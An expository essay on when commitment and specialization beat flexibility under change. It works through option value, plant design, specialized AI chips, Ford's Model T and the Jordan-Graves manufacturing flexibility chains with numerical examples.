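# When Commitment and Specialization Outperform Flexibility Under Change

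## Flexibility, commitment and how to compare them

Flexibility is the ability to change course later with little loss. Commitment means putting resources into one path in a way that is hard to undo. Firms choose between the two when they build factories, workers when they train, and governments when they decide whether to clear a forest. Since the 1970s, economists have developed a large body of theory on when it is better to wait. Most people take from it the advice to keep options open because the future is uncertain.

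Many people and firms give up flexibility, though, including some in trades that change fast. One reason is that making a lot of one thing, or making it for a long time, tends to lower the cost of each unit. New knowledge can also become outdated before its benefits outweigh the effort of acquiring it, and a firm that visibly cannot retreat may deter a rival. Why anyone would give up flexibility also matters to some theorists of artificial intelligence, who predict that capable agents will keep their options open whatever their goals. To weigh these reasons, we need to compare flexibility and commitment on one scale, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough for that.

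### A school-leaver's choice

A sixteen-year-old might choose between training as a toolmaker and staying in general schooling. Training as a toolmaker is a form of specialization, which means fitting equipment, skills or an organization to a narrow task, raising performance there and lowering it elsewhere. It is also a commitment, because the years spent training cannot be recovered. The two usually go together, often because specialization creates the commitment. A steel plant can only make steel, as Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, so when demand for steel falls, the owner cannot get the money back by selling the plant. But commitment can also occur without specialization, as when a tenant signs a ten-year lease on a bare room.

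The toolmaker's switching cost is the fees and lost wages from retraining for another trade. Hedging means dividing resources among several paths so that no single change ruins them all, as when a trainee spends half the week on toolmaking and half on bookkeeping. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more knowledge. If the town's one big factory will announce next spring whether it is staying, waiting a year to choose could be worth a good deal.

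Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, studied roughly this choice using 1990s surveys of men in eleven countries with large vocational systems. At sixteen, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap closed by 2.1 points a decade, so the generalists pulled ahead only at about 49, or about 54 after adjusting for literacy scores.

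The study compares older and younger men at one point in time instead of following the same men through life, so it assumes that each kind of schooling drew similar people over the decades. The researchers are more confident that the gap closes than they are about its starting size. Austrian records of plant closures, where the job losses came from an outside shock, show a similar pattern. After a closure, young blue-collar workers, who have more vocational training, had higher employment rates than young white-collar workers, but past fifty their rates were lower.

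Bárány and Holzheu (2025), in *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization*, found that among American and French workers who had lost their jobs, those with unusual skill sets took longer to find new ones, because fewer jobs suited them, but earned more once they did. The value of specializing also depends on how quickly the skills become outdated. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that the initially high return to applied science and engineering degrees falls by more than half in the first decade of work, which they connect to how quickly those jobs change.

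### The standard case for waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made the classic argument for flexibility in 1974. Clearing a forest for farmland is irreversible. The value of the crops is fairly predictable. The value of what lives in the forest is less certain, but research may reveal it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be precious, preserving it is worth 320 in total and clearing it 140. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be ordinary, preserving it is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. A government that waits can therefore preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, a choice it would lose by clearing the land today.

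In symbols, with A and B as the uncertain later benefits of clearing and preserving, the gain from deciding after the news instead of before it is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over what might happen. This is never negative, because choosing with the facts in hand cannot do worse on average than choosing blind.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the parallel theory for business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two theories are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they are related but measure different things. The environmental version measures only the value of learning, given that the land stays preserved, while the business version measures the net value of postponing investment.

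The business version can change decisions a lot. In one of Pindyck's examples, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a 10 percent interest rate, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86 and the firm should wait, even though building now would make money on average. McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

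Besides uncertainty, the argument requires a choice that is hard to reverse and useful information that arrives in time to act on it. Fisher states that postponing gains nothing when there is nothing to learn. Waiting also means losing income. If the widget factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, even though the price may still halve, because the income lost in a year of waiting outweighs the protection against a price drop. Waiting can also be pointless when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for one firm, or when a patent is about to expire. Delay can itself be irreversible. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, holding off saves money that nobody could recover later, but it also lets the warming build up.

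People seem to be bad at weighing flexibility against commitment intuitively. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping doors open*, had participants play a computer game with several rooms that paid out money, where the door to a neglected room slowly shrank and then vanished. Players kept going back to save doors, even though this lost them more money than the rooms could add. They still did this after practice and when told about the payoffs. The last experiment suggested that the players disliked losing a door more than they wanted the flexibility.

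### A worked example

Suppose a general plan always yields 6 a year because its holder can adapt to new conditions at no cost. A specialized plan yields 10 a year while conditions fit it and 2 a year after they change. Conditions fit in the first year, and the change occurs with probability q in each later year. Income next year is worth 0.9 times the same income this year, so a steady 1 a year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

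The general plan is therefore worth 60. As for the specialized plan, suppose first that its owner never revises it. It pays at least 2 a year come what may, and that part is worth 20. The other 8 arrives only for as long as the change has not come. Each year its expected present value shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for the delay and by a further factor of 1 − q for the risk, so the whole plan is worth

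20 + 8 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

This equals 60 when q is one in nine, or about 11 percent. If change comes less than once every nine years on average, it is better to specialize and never change the plan, even though the plan will one day be nearly useless. The general plan is better if change comes more often.

The future is uncertain here, but the risk is the same every year, so watching for a year would reveal nothing about the next. Waiting therefore would not help, and option value in the sense of Arrow and Fisher is zero.

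Hedging does not raise the average either. Someone who puts half of everything into each plan gets the average of the two values, which can never beat the better of the two. Hedging does narrow the range of outcomes. The specialized plan is worth 28 if the change comes in the second year and 100 if it never comes, while the half-and-half mixture is worth 44 and 80 in the same cases. Someone who could not survive the 28 might sensibly accept a lower average as insurance, but that does not make the mixture more productive.

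Most real specialists adapt after a change. If the owner can commit again each time, at a retooling cost K, and changes keep coming with the same probability q in every year after the first, the plan yields 10 every year, worth 100, minus an expected retooling cost of qK a year from the second year on. A steady 1 a year starting in the second year is worth 9, so the total is 100 − 9qK. With K at 10, this beats the general plan as long as q is below about 44 percent, which means changes come less often than about once every two and a quarter years on average.

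| Yearly chance of change | General plan | Specialize once, never revise | Specialize again after each change (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 60 | 75 | 96 |
| 20% | 60 | 49 | 82 |
| 40% | 60 | 37 | 64 |
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 46 |

So the break-even point moves from 11 percent to 44 percent without any change in the world or in what specialization yields. The only difference is that the owner can recommit. Someone who asks whether specialization survives change, and has in mind a specialist who commits once and is then stuck, will get a much gloomier answer than the facts call for. (Retreating to the general plan after the first change, at the same cost of 10, gives the same break-even of 44 percent.)

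The break-even depends heavily on K, the cost of recommitting. It falls to 22 percent at K = 20 and is back at 11 percent at K = 40, where the owner does about as well without retooling. Below a K of about 4.4, the specialist wins even if conditions change every year. The contrast between flexibility and specialization mostly disappears at that end, because a specialist who can retool for almost nothing is in effect flexible.

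The size of the specialist's advantage matters too. If the general plan yields 8 instead of 6, the break-even falls to about 4 percent for the owner who never revises and 22 percent for the one who retools at a cost of 10. If it yields 4, the figures are 33 and 67 percent. Knowing that an industry is changing quickly therefore does little to show whether commitment or flexibility is better, because it gives a rough idea of q but not of the specialist's advantage or the cost of recommitting.

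### Change, profit and survival

In the example, more change always helps the general plan because its holder can adapt at no cost, which is a generous assumption. The economist John Sutton, in *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival in an (Objective) Model of Knightian Uncertainty*, included a cost of adapting for the flexible firm and found a different pattern. In Sutton's model, each market has room for one firm, which earns 1 per period, and demand moves to a new product with probability p. A narrow firm pays 1 to learn a single product. When demand moves, it has no head start over newcomers and loses the market. A broad firm pays 2c, somewhat more than 1, to master two underlying technologies. When demand moves, it needs only one new technology, at cost c, and keeps the market.

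With c at 0.95 and the same discount factor of 0.9, Sutton's formulas show that flexibility does best against specialization at intermediate rates of change. If demand never moves, the narrow firm makes 9 and the broad firm 8.1. If demand moves half the time, the narrow firm makes 0.8 and the broad firm 3.8. If it moves every period, the narrow firm makes nothing and the broad firm loses about 0.5, because it spends more on adapting than it earns.

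Sutton also looked at firms that cannot put a probability on change and so act on different hunches. Over a wide range of costs, flexible firms end up holding nearly every market because nothing displaces them once they are established. Yet in part of that range, they earn less over their lifetimes than narrow firms do in almost every possible course of events. Counting survivors can therefore overstate the benefits of flexibility.

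Looking only at winners can exaggerate the value of commitment just as easily. The business scholar Pankaj Ghemawat argued in a 1991 book that commitment, meaning the tendency of a strategy to persist, is the key to lasting success. He cited Honda's 1959 move into marketing motorcycles in America. Scherer (1992), reviewing the book, replied that Yamaha, BMW and Triumph had made similar commitments and done less well.

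### What the arithmetic leaves out

The worked example assumes that the owner knows q, notices the change at once, and makes a choice that nobody else reacts to. Real owners have to guess q, and trying out alternatives to learn more takes resources away from whatever already works. An organization may take years to notice a change, or may rebuild itself for one that soon reverses. A rival who sees a firm sink its money into a market may also decide to stay out, which gives commitment a value that does not depend on q.

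The yields are also fixed. In practice, the specialist's 10 can rise with volume and experience, which puts anyone who has divided their effort at a disadvantage. Change also doesn't always cut a specialist's income. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* projects the effects of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, taking over some office and administrative tasks. It projects that workers who specialized in processing information will leave and take wage losses, while workers in the same occupations who specialized in dealing with customers and coordinating others will stay and earn more.

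## Fixed costs, economies of scale and specialized equipment

A specialist's yield can rise with volume partly because some costs are fixed. Suppose a furniture maker pays 1,000 each season for the drawings, moulds and trial runs needed to set up each chair design, plus 5 for every chair. Making 200 chairs of one design costs 2,000, or 10 each, while making 100 chairs of each of two designs costs 3,000, or 15 each. This fall in cost per unit as more is produced per period is called an economy of scale.

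At a price of 20 a chair, the second design doesn't pay for itself even as a hedge against changes in taste. Suppose each design has a chance q of flopping, independently of the other, and the firm finds out before it makes any chairs. If one design flops, its buyers take the other. A firm with one design loses its sales with probability q, and a firm with two loses them only if both flop, which has probability q². With 200 buyers and a margin of 15 a chair, the second design adds 3,000 × q(1 − q) on average. Since q(1 − q) is never more than a quarter, this is at most 750, which is less than the 1,000 the design costs.

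With 400 buyers, the gain doubles, and the second design pays for itself whenever the chance of a flop is between about 21 and 79 percent. So in the same unpredictable market, a small firm may do best with one design and a larger rival with two.

### How finely to divide the work

Skills also have fixed costs. A surgeon spends years learning to operate, and that training is more worthwhile the more operations the surgeon goes on to perform. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work, since nobody can make a living from a narrow task that few customers want. But Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that in modern economies the limit is more often the cost of coordinating specialists.

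In their model, a product requires a great many tasks, all essential, and n identical workers split them equally. Each worker then has n times as long for each task as someone who does everything alone, and can spend part of that time getting better at it. Output per person rises in proportion to n^θ, where θ measures how strongly learning time raises productivity on a task. Without coordination problems, everyone in the market would join one team, and only the size of the market would limit the team. But larger teams have more shirking, more misunderstandings and more chances for one member to hold up the rest. The best team size is where the gain from another specialist equals the added loss from these problems.

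As an illustration, let output per person in a team of n be 10√n and the coordination cost per person be n − 1. Someone working alone produces 10. The best team has 25 members, who net 26 each. In a team of 100 they would net only 1 each, so a town of 100 people does much better as four teams than as one. In a village of 15, market size limits the team, as in Smith's account. If better general knowledge raises output per person to 12√n, the best team grows to 36. If each extra member adds 2 to the coordination cost per person instead of 1, the best team shrinks to 6. Frequent change probably raises coordination costs, because specialists have to fit their work together again after each change.

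Becker and Murphy support the model with examples instead of measurements. They estimate that at most 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians in recent years. That fits their view that growing knowledge encourages specialization, but markets grew too, so it also fits Smith's. Their example of pediatricians separates the two explanations better. A large city has enough sick children to support a specialist in many childhood diseases, yet most of its pediatricians don't specialize. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. Pediatricians do specialize in liver disease and cancer, where diagnosis and treatment require much more knowledge.

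### A dedicated plant and a tolerable one

A plant can be built to do very well at one level of output or tolerably at many. George Stigler compared the two in a 1939 article, writing that a plant certain to make X units a week will have lower costs at that output than one "passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week" (quoted in Weiss, 2001, *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*). Lev (1984), in *The Role of Flexibility in the Design, Acquisition, and Use*, sets out the assumptions that the firm must meet whatever demand arrives, as a public utility does, that it knows in advance how demand will vary, and that it must choose one plant for the whole period.

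Suppose a week's output of x units costs 100 + 0.10(x − 100)² in a dedicated plant and 130 + 0.04(x − 100)² in a flexible one. These figures exclude materials, which cost the same per unit in both. Output averages 100 units a week. In a week of exactly 100 units, the dedicated plant is cheaper by 30. In a week of 70 or 130 units, the dedicated plant costs 190 and the flexible plant costs 166.

Average weekly cost depends on the average of (x − 100)², which is the variance of output, V, when the mean is 100. The dedicated plant costs 100 + 0.10V a week on average, and the flexible plant costs 130 + 0.04V. The dedicated plant is therefore cheaper when V is below 500, a standard deviation of about 22, and the flexible plant is cheaper above that.

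Only the variance of output around 100 matters here, because cost depends only on the squared distance from that level. Busy weeks count the same as equally distant slack ones, and neither the order of the weeks nor the frequency of change makes a difference. A firm whose output alternates between 85 and 115 every week has a variance of 225 and should build the dedicated plant. A firm that spends ten years at 60 and then ten years at 140 has a variance of 1,600. If it can't rebuild in between, it should build the flexible plant, even though its conditions change only once in twenty years.

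The same amount of fluctuation hurts the dedicated plant more if the average has also shifted lastingly away from 100. If the mean moves to μ, the average squared distance becomes V + (μ − 100)². At a mean of 120, the shift alone uses up 400 of the 500, and the dedicated plant can tolerate a standard deviation of only 10. Above a mean of about 122, it loses even if output is perfectly steady. With other cost curves, other features of demand would also matter, such as the frequency of rare peaks if the plant could not make more than 130 units.

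Stigler measured flexibility by how gently the cost per unit rises on either side of its minimum, and predicted that firms would choose flatter curves as their output varied more. Lev points out that Stigler assumed, without saying so, that the plants being compared have their lowest unit cost at the same output. If one is cheapest at a low output and the other at a high one, more variable output can favour the plant with the steeper curve. Measuring the curvature of total cost, as in the example above, avoids the problem.

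### Room to use later information

Lev describes three definitions of flexibility that the economists Thomas Marschak and Richard Nelson proposed in 1962, meant to cover any first step, including the choice of a plant. Under the simplest, a first step is more flexible if it leaves more choices open for later. The other two compare costs. Roughly, one option is more flexible than another if there is a limit to how much more it can cost but no limit to how much it can save.

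Stigler's two plants fit this definition well. The flexible plant costs at most 30 more per week than the other, but it saves 120 when output is 150 and 570 when output is 200. As Lev notes, though, the definition predicts little, because it implies only that the flexible option will do better once conditions vary enough.

As with waiting, the extra choices help only if information arrives in time to act on it. In Stigler's case it always does, because the orders come in before the plant fills them. The economist Clem Tisdell considered a firm that must set its output before it knows the price. The firm plans for the average price every time, and a dedicated plant can be cheaper at the planned output. Tisdell found that more uncertainty of this kind favours the less flexible plant.

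Lev concludes that the demand for flexibility depends on how much uncertainty will clear up before the next decision, not on the total amount. A bakery that must start its ovens at four in the morning gains little from being able to bake any quantity if it can't tell by then how many customers will come.

Weiss used data on 299 American manufacturing industries from 1962 to 1989 to study which industries choose flexible plants. In concentrated and fast-growing industries, the cost of making one more unit rose less steeply with output, which Weiss takes as a sign of flexibility. But demand never fluctuates in the model behind the study. Its "flexible" plant has a higher fixed cost but makes each extra unit more cheaply, which would suit a large steady market just as well as a variable one. The findings may therefore reflect economies of scale as much as flexibility.

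Fixed costs can also favour the general machine over the specialized one. Lev gives the example of someone who needs a car for both city and highway driving. Two specialized cars would each do their job better, but owning both would roughly double the holding costs, so a compromise car is often the better buy. A good rental market would weaken this argument, since the driver could rent each kind of car only when needed.

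### General and specialized chips

For decades, most computer users compromised by relying on one general-purpose processor. In 1969, the Japanese company Busicom wanted a chip that would only run a calculator. Intel instead built a programmable chip, the 4004, released in 1971, and general-purpose processors went on to dominate computing. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that these processors dominated because they improved so quickly that a specialized chip's lead soon disappeared.

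Electric motors are a contrasting case. Around 1917, when a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 motor that customers could attach to various household appliances. Motors never improved fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers eventually put a different motor in each appliance.

A specialized chip is faster because its designers can make compromises that would be unacceptable in a general one. A general processor must handle unpredictable work, so it uses much of its space for memory that keeps data close at hand. A chip built for a narrower set of calculations can use that space for more arithmetic. Thompson and Spanuth compare a general processor that does 28 calculations at once with a graphics processor that does 3,584, each at about a third of the speed. Specializing helps most when the work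 splits into many parallel parts, arrives in a regular pattern, requires little data from memory and tolerates imprecise numbers.

In their account, steady improvement in general chips threatens a specialized chip, whereas the specialist in the earlier example faced a sudden change in conditions. According to American government price data, the performance per dollar of general chips rose 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008 and 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. A tenfold improvement takes about 6 years at 48 percent a year and about 30 years at 8 percent.

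Thompson and Spanuth also cite a standard speed test on which improvement slowed less sharply, from 52 percent a year before 2005 to 22 percent afterwards. At those rates, the time needed for a tenfold improvement roughly doubled, from between 5 and 6 years to nearly 12. A tenfold lead lasts much longer than it used to on either measure, but the 30-year figure is more favourable to specialized chips.

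A chip doesn't have to stay ahead for its whole life to be worth buying, because its early lead counts too. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the buyer spends the same money either on one specialized chip or on a succession of general chips that lasts T years. The specialized chip is better when

P_s / P_u ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T ln(1 + λ)).

Here P_s / P_u is the specialized chip's speed divided by that of today's general chip, and λ is the yearly improvement in general chips. The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the T years, with today's speed set to 1.

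The length of T depends on how many buyers share the cost of the design. Thompson and Spanuth put the design at $30 million and the cost of making each chip at $50. A general chip costs $100 in all, including its share of fixed costs, and lasts four years. If the producer makes N specialized chips, then

T = 2 × (1 + 30,000,000 / (50N)).

A small production run makes each specialized chip expensive, so the same money would buy a long series of general chips, and the later ones would be fast. A specialized chip that is ten times as fast as a general chip breaks even at about 167,000 units if general chips improve by 48 percent a year, and at 27,000 if they improve by 8 percent. For a specialized chip that is twice as fast, the break-even volume falls from about a million units to 81,000.

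With a run of 27,000, however, each specialized chip costs about $1,160, as much as a 46-year supply of general chips. The comparison assumes that the buyer uses the specialized chip for all 46 years, which few buyers would. A more realistic test compares its price with the cost of getting the same work from general chips during the years when the specialized chip is useful. A tenfold chip replaces ten general ones, which cost $25 a year each at first and less as they improve. The table applies this test to Thompson and Spanuth's cost figures, ignoring interest, electricity and software.

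| Useful life of a chip ten times as fast | Units needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Units needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 191,000 | 157,000 |
| 2 years | 101,000 | 73,000 |
| 4 years | 66,000 | 37,000 |
| 8 years | 54,000 | 21,000 |

If the chip stays useful for eight years, the slowdown in general chips' improvement cuts the required volume by more than half. If it is useful for only one year, the slowdown makes little difference, because general chips can't close a tenfold gap in a year at either rate. The specialized chip's prospects then depend mostly on how soon its intended workload changes.

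The volumes rise in proportion to the design cost. The $30 million is for an older manufacturing process. Thompson and Spanuth put a design on the newest one at about $80 million in 2018, which would multiply every figure in the table by 2.7. Rewriting software is a further cost. At their estimate of $11 a line, converting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and converting one the size of Microsoft Office costs about $500 million. Firms face this switching cost in both directions, so a firm that has moved to specialized chips will also be slow to return to general ones.

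Thompson and Spanuth think the move to specialized chips reinforces itself. Buyers who switch no longer help pay for the next generation of general chips, so those chips improve more slowly and more buyers switch. If so, the value of staying flexible depends partly on how many others do the same, and users with too little volume to justify their own chip end up worse off because others specialized. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The number of manufacturers able to make the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to 4 in 2014–16, but Thompson and Spanuth also say that physical limits on shrinking components were perhaps the main outside cause of the slowdown.

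### How an AI chip can lose its value early

Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, suit specialized chips well because most of their work is simple arithmetic that can run in parallel. In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that can only run neural networks. Experts put the fixed cost in the tens of millions of dollars. Google reported a performance gain equal to seven years of ordinary progress in chips, and said that the data centres it avoided building made the project worthwhile. Because Google was its own customer, it could much more easily predict how many chips it would need.

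Chips that depended on outside programmers and buyers were less successful. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. They dropped the line three years later, partly because it was so difficult to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, had to downsize after three years because it sold too few.

Designers can build narrower chips than Google did. They can design a chip for one network architecture (one arrangement of layers and connections) or fix the trained values of a single model permanently in the circuits. A narrower chip can leave out more general-purpose circuitry, but it also becomes useless more easily. A chip for neural networks in general can remain useful after a change of architecture, as long as the new one relies on similar arithmetic. The owner of a chip that fits only one architecture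 may be stuck running old models after such a change. A chip with one model fixed in its circuits loses most of its value as soon as users prefer a newer model, even one with the same architecture.

New methods can also remove the conditions that made the chip fast. A model that fetches data from memory in unpredictable patterns, or needs more precise numbers, would lose much of the benefit of a chip designed for regular memory access and low-precision arithmetic. Even a chip that still works perfectly can be a poor investment if demand for its one task proves too small to cover the cost of designing it.

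A specialized chip with a short useful life can still recover its cost if its speed advantage is large enough. On the table's assumptions, with general chips improving 8 percent a year, a chip that is a hundred times as fast but useful for only one year breaks even at about 13,000 units, compared with 21,000 for a chip that is ten times as fast and useful for eight years. To keep the advantage, the owner then has to pay for a new design every year, which corresponds to the retooling cost K in the earlier example. A chip also takes time to design and manufacture, and if that takes longer than the model stays in use, the chip will be worthless however fast it is.

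## Flexible and dedicated factories

Ford built the Model T from 1908 to 1927, and few companies have fitted themselves so closely to one product. The car cost about $850 at its launch and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne told this story as a warning in a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article. As AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve* recounts, Frank Andress had argued in 1954 that as a firm makes more of a product, it gets better at making it and its costs fall. Abernathy and Wayne agreed that costs fall this way, but they thought a firm that pursues the savings hard enough loses its ability to make anything else.

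By their figures, the Model T took over Ford's range in less than two years, and the average price of a Ford fell over that time from more than $5,000 to about $3,000, adjusted for inflation. Part of that drop probably occurred because Ford stopped selling its more expensive cars. The later reductions owed more to standardization. With only one chassis to build, Ford could buy machines that did a single operation on a single part, divide the work into short repetitive jobs and make more of its own parts and materials. Each of these steps made the Model T cheaper but also made it harder for Ford to introduce any other car.

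By the 1920s, buyers wanted closed, more comfortable cars, and General Motors (GM) offered a range of them. Ford put closed bodies on the Model T's chassis, which was designed for a light open car, and kept cutting the price. It stopped producing the Model T in May 1927 and didn't show the replacement, the Model A, until December. Estimates of the changeover's cost range from about $200 million to $250 million.

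That was a huge sum at the time, but Ford had made about 15 million Model Ts, so even the higher estimate comes to only about $17 a car. The loss from customers who bought a Chevrolet in the meantime is harder to estimate. Ford's mistake may well have been waiting so long to specialize again, rather than specializing in the first place.

In a 1978 book, Abernathy called the general problem the "productivity dilemma". A young industry has many competing designs and uses general-purpose equipment. As one design wins, firms buy dedicated machinery and productivity rises, but innovation shrinks to small refinements because larger changes would make the machinery useless. Abernathy drew this pattern largely from the history of American car plants. It is hard to tell how much innovation slowed there because of the machinery and how much because fewer large improvements remained as the product matured.

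### What flexibility adds to sales

A firm with flexible factories can also sell more, because it can make whichever product customers want. Suppose a firm has two plants, each able to make 100 cars, and two models. Demand for each model is 50 or 150 with equal chance, independently of the other. If each plant is dedicated to one model, the firm sells 50 of a model when demand is low and 100 when it is high, or 150 cars on average across both models. If both plants can make both models, the firm can meet any total demand up to 200. Total demand is 100 a quarter of the time and at least 200 the rest of the time, so the firm sells 175 cars on average.

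Flexibility increases sales only in years when demand is high for one model and low for the other. Dedicated plants then sell 150 cars and flexible ones sell 200. When demand is low for both models, flexible plants have nothing better to switch to, and when it is high for both, they have no spare capacity. If ρ is the correlation between the two demands, flexibility adds 25(1 − ρ) cars on average. That is 50 if the demands always move in opposite directions and zero if they always move together.

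The firm has to weigh this against the investment needed to equip a plant for several products, which can also make the plant less productive. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that time lost switching between products significantly lowers productivity, and that car plants need more labour per car and stop more often when the mix of options varies from day to day.

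The table shows how large such a penalty can be before dedicated plants do better. The penalty is an added cost per car in the third column and a lost share of each plant's capacity in the last.

| Correlation of the two demands | Average sales, flexible plants (dedicated: 150) | Break-even extra cost per car, as a share of the dedicated margin | Break-even loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 200 | 25% | 25% |
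| 0 | 175 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 162.5 | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 150 | 0% | 0% |

When demand for each model is independent, flexibility raises sales by a sixth, but an extra cost per car of a seventh of the margin cancels the benefit because the firm pays it on every car, not just the additional ones. Even a severe recession or fuel shortage strengthens the case for dedicated plants if it affects both models alike.

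The gain from flexibility also depends on how much demand varies. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) uses almost the same example but lets demand for each product be 50, 100 or 150 with equal chance. Flexible plants then sell 178 units on average and dedicated ones 167, so adding a middle outcome cuts the gain from 25 to 11. The firm could get about the same increase by keeping its plants dedicated and adding 15 units of capacity to each, though more capacity would then stand idle. Flexibility doesn't increase sales if the plants are so small that they are always full, or so large that they can meet any demand.

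### Linking plants in a chain

William Jordan of GM's research laboratories and Stephen Graves of MIT wrote their 1995 paper in response to a problem carmakers faced. One to three years before production starts, carmakers decide which plants will build which models, and the sales forecasts they used were typically off by about 40 percent. Making every plant able to build every model would deal with this, but it would be enormously expensive.

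The simulation had ten plants and ten products. Each plant could make 100 units, and demand for each product averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 40, independent of demand for the others. Each of the many runs drew demands at random and assigned production to maximize sales.

| Arrangement | Product–plant links | Average sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant makes one product | 10 | 853 |
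| Five separate pairs of plants, each sharing two products | 20 | 896 |
| One chain through all ten plants | 20 | 950 |
| Every plant makes every product | 100 | 954 |

In the chain, plants 1 and 2 can make product A, plants 2 and 3 product B, plants 3 and 4 product C, and so on around to product J, which plants 10 and 1 can make. The chain yields 96 percent of the extra sales from full flexibility, with a fifth of the links. The five pairs have as many links as the chain but yield 43 percent of those extra sales.

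The chain works because capacity can move along it in small steps. Suppose demand is 140 for A, 60 for D, and 100 for every other product. Plant 1 makes 100 of A. Plant 2 makes the other 40 and only 60 of B, so plant 3 makes 40 of B and 60 of C. Plant 4 makes the remaining 40 of C and all 60 of D. The firm fills every order, even though no plant can make both A and D. In the paired arrangement, the firm could not use the spare capacity from D to make A, and it would lose 40 sales.

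A longer chain also pools more products, and a shortfall in one tends to offset a surplus in another. Jordan and Graves give a formula for the case where total capacity equals average total demand. If m products, each with average demand μ and standard deviation σ, are in K separate chains, expected sales are about

mμ − 0.4σ√(m²ρ + Km(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between any two demands. The formula treats each chain as fully flexible inside. With their numbers, going from ten separate plants to one chain raises expected sales from about 840 to 950 when demands are independent. At a correlation of 0.3 it raises them only to about 903, and at 1 not at all.

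The last link matters most. With nine links added to the dedicated plants, the chain is still open, and sales are 929. The tenth link, which lets plant 1 make product J, raises sales by 21, more than twice the average gain from the first nine. Without it, only plant 10 can make J when J sells unexpectedly well, and plant 1 has nothing else to make when A sells badly.

Jordan and Graves also tested the idea on sixteen GM-like vehicles whose demands were partly correlated. Adding six links to the planned assignments gave 94 percent of the benefit of adding all 110 possible links. A different set of six did about as well, so a firm can choose the cheapest links. For example, it doesn't have to build trucks and cars on the same line if one plant can build trucks and vans and another can build vans and cars.

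So a firm rarely has to choose between a dedicated factory and one that can make anything. Plants that each make two similar products keep most of the advantages of specialization, and the network can still adapt. The simulation leaves out costs, however, and assumes that managers see demand before they decide what to build.

### When chains fall short

Later work found that chains capture less of the benefit of full flexibility in very large systems. Chou, Chua and colleagues (2010), in *Design for Process Flexibility*, showed that with independent, normally distributed demands and a standard deviation of a third of the mean, a chain sells about 99 percent as much as full flexibility with ten plants and close to 97 percent even with arbitrarily many. Dedicated plants would already sell about 87 percent as much. The chain's share of the sales that full flexibility adds therefore falls from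 about 94 percent with ten plants to between 70 and 77 percent in very large systems. If demand is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the mean, this share falls to a little over half.

Their most damaging example instead concentrates demand on a single product. Suppose there are a hundred plants, each able to make one unit a year, and each year customers want a hundred units of one randomly chosen product and none of the others. Total demand always equals total capacity, so a firm with fully flexible plants sells all hundred units. In a chain, only two plants can make the product, so the firm sells two.

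Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Random Regular Graphs in Sparse Network Designs*, worked out how many links a large system needs when demand for each product disappears entirely with probability q and the surviving products sell correspondingly more. A plant with d products stands idle if all of them fail, which happens with probability q^d. To keep the loss below a fraction ε of full-flexibility sales, each plant therefore needs roughly

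d ≥ log(1/ε) / log(1/q)

products. If one product in ten fails, two products per plant keep the loss from idle plants to about 1 percent. If half fail, two products leave a quarter of the plants idle, and the same 1 percent target takes about seven.

Li and colleagues proved that a particular kind of random network comes close to this minimum when the allowed loss is small. Every plant gets the same number of products, so none is especially exposed. The links are scattered across the system instead of connecting neighbours, so a local run of failures doesn't cut off a group of plants. They also note that the long chain is not always the best design, even among those with only two products per plant. Désir, Goyal and colleagues showed in *Sparse Process Flexibility Designs* (2016) that a disconnected arrangement can beat it, though the chain came very close to the best in their tests.

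Some shortfalls have nothing to do with how the assembly plants are linked. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, based on a 2003 paper by Graves and Brian Tomlin, give an example with two production stages, such as engines and assembly. There are two equally likely demand scenarios. The first stage falls 50 units short in one, and the second stage falls 50 short in the other. Each stage on its own has an average shortfall of 25 units, but the whole supply chain always falls 50 short because one of the stages limits output in each scenario.

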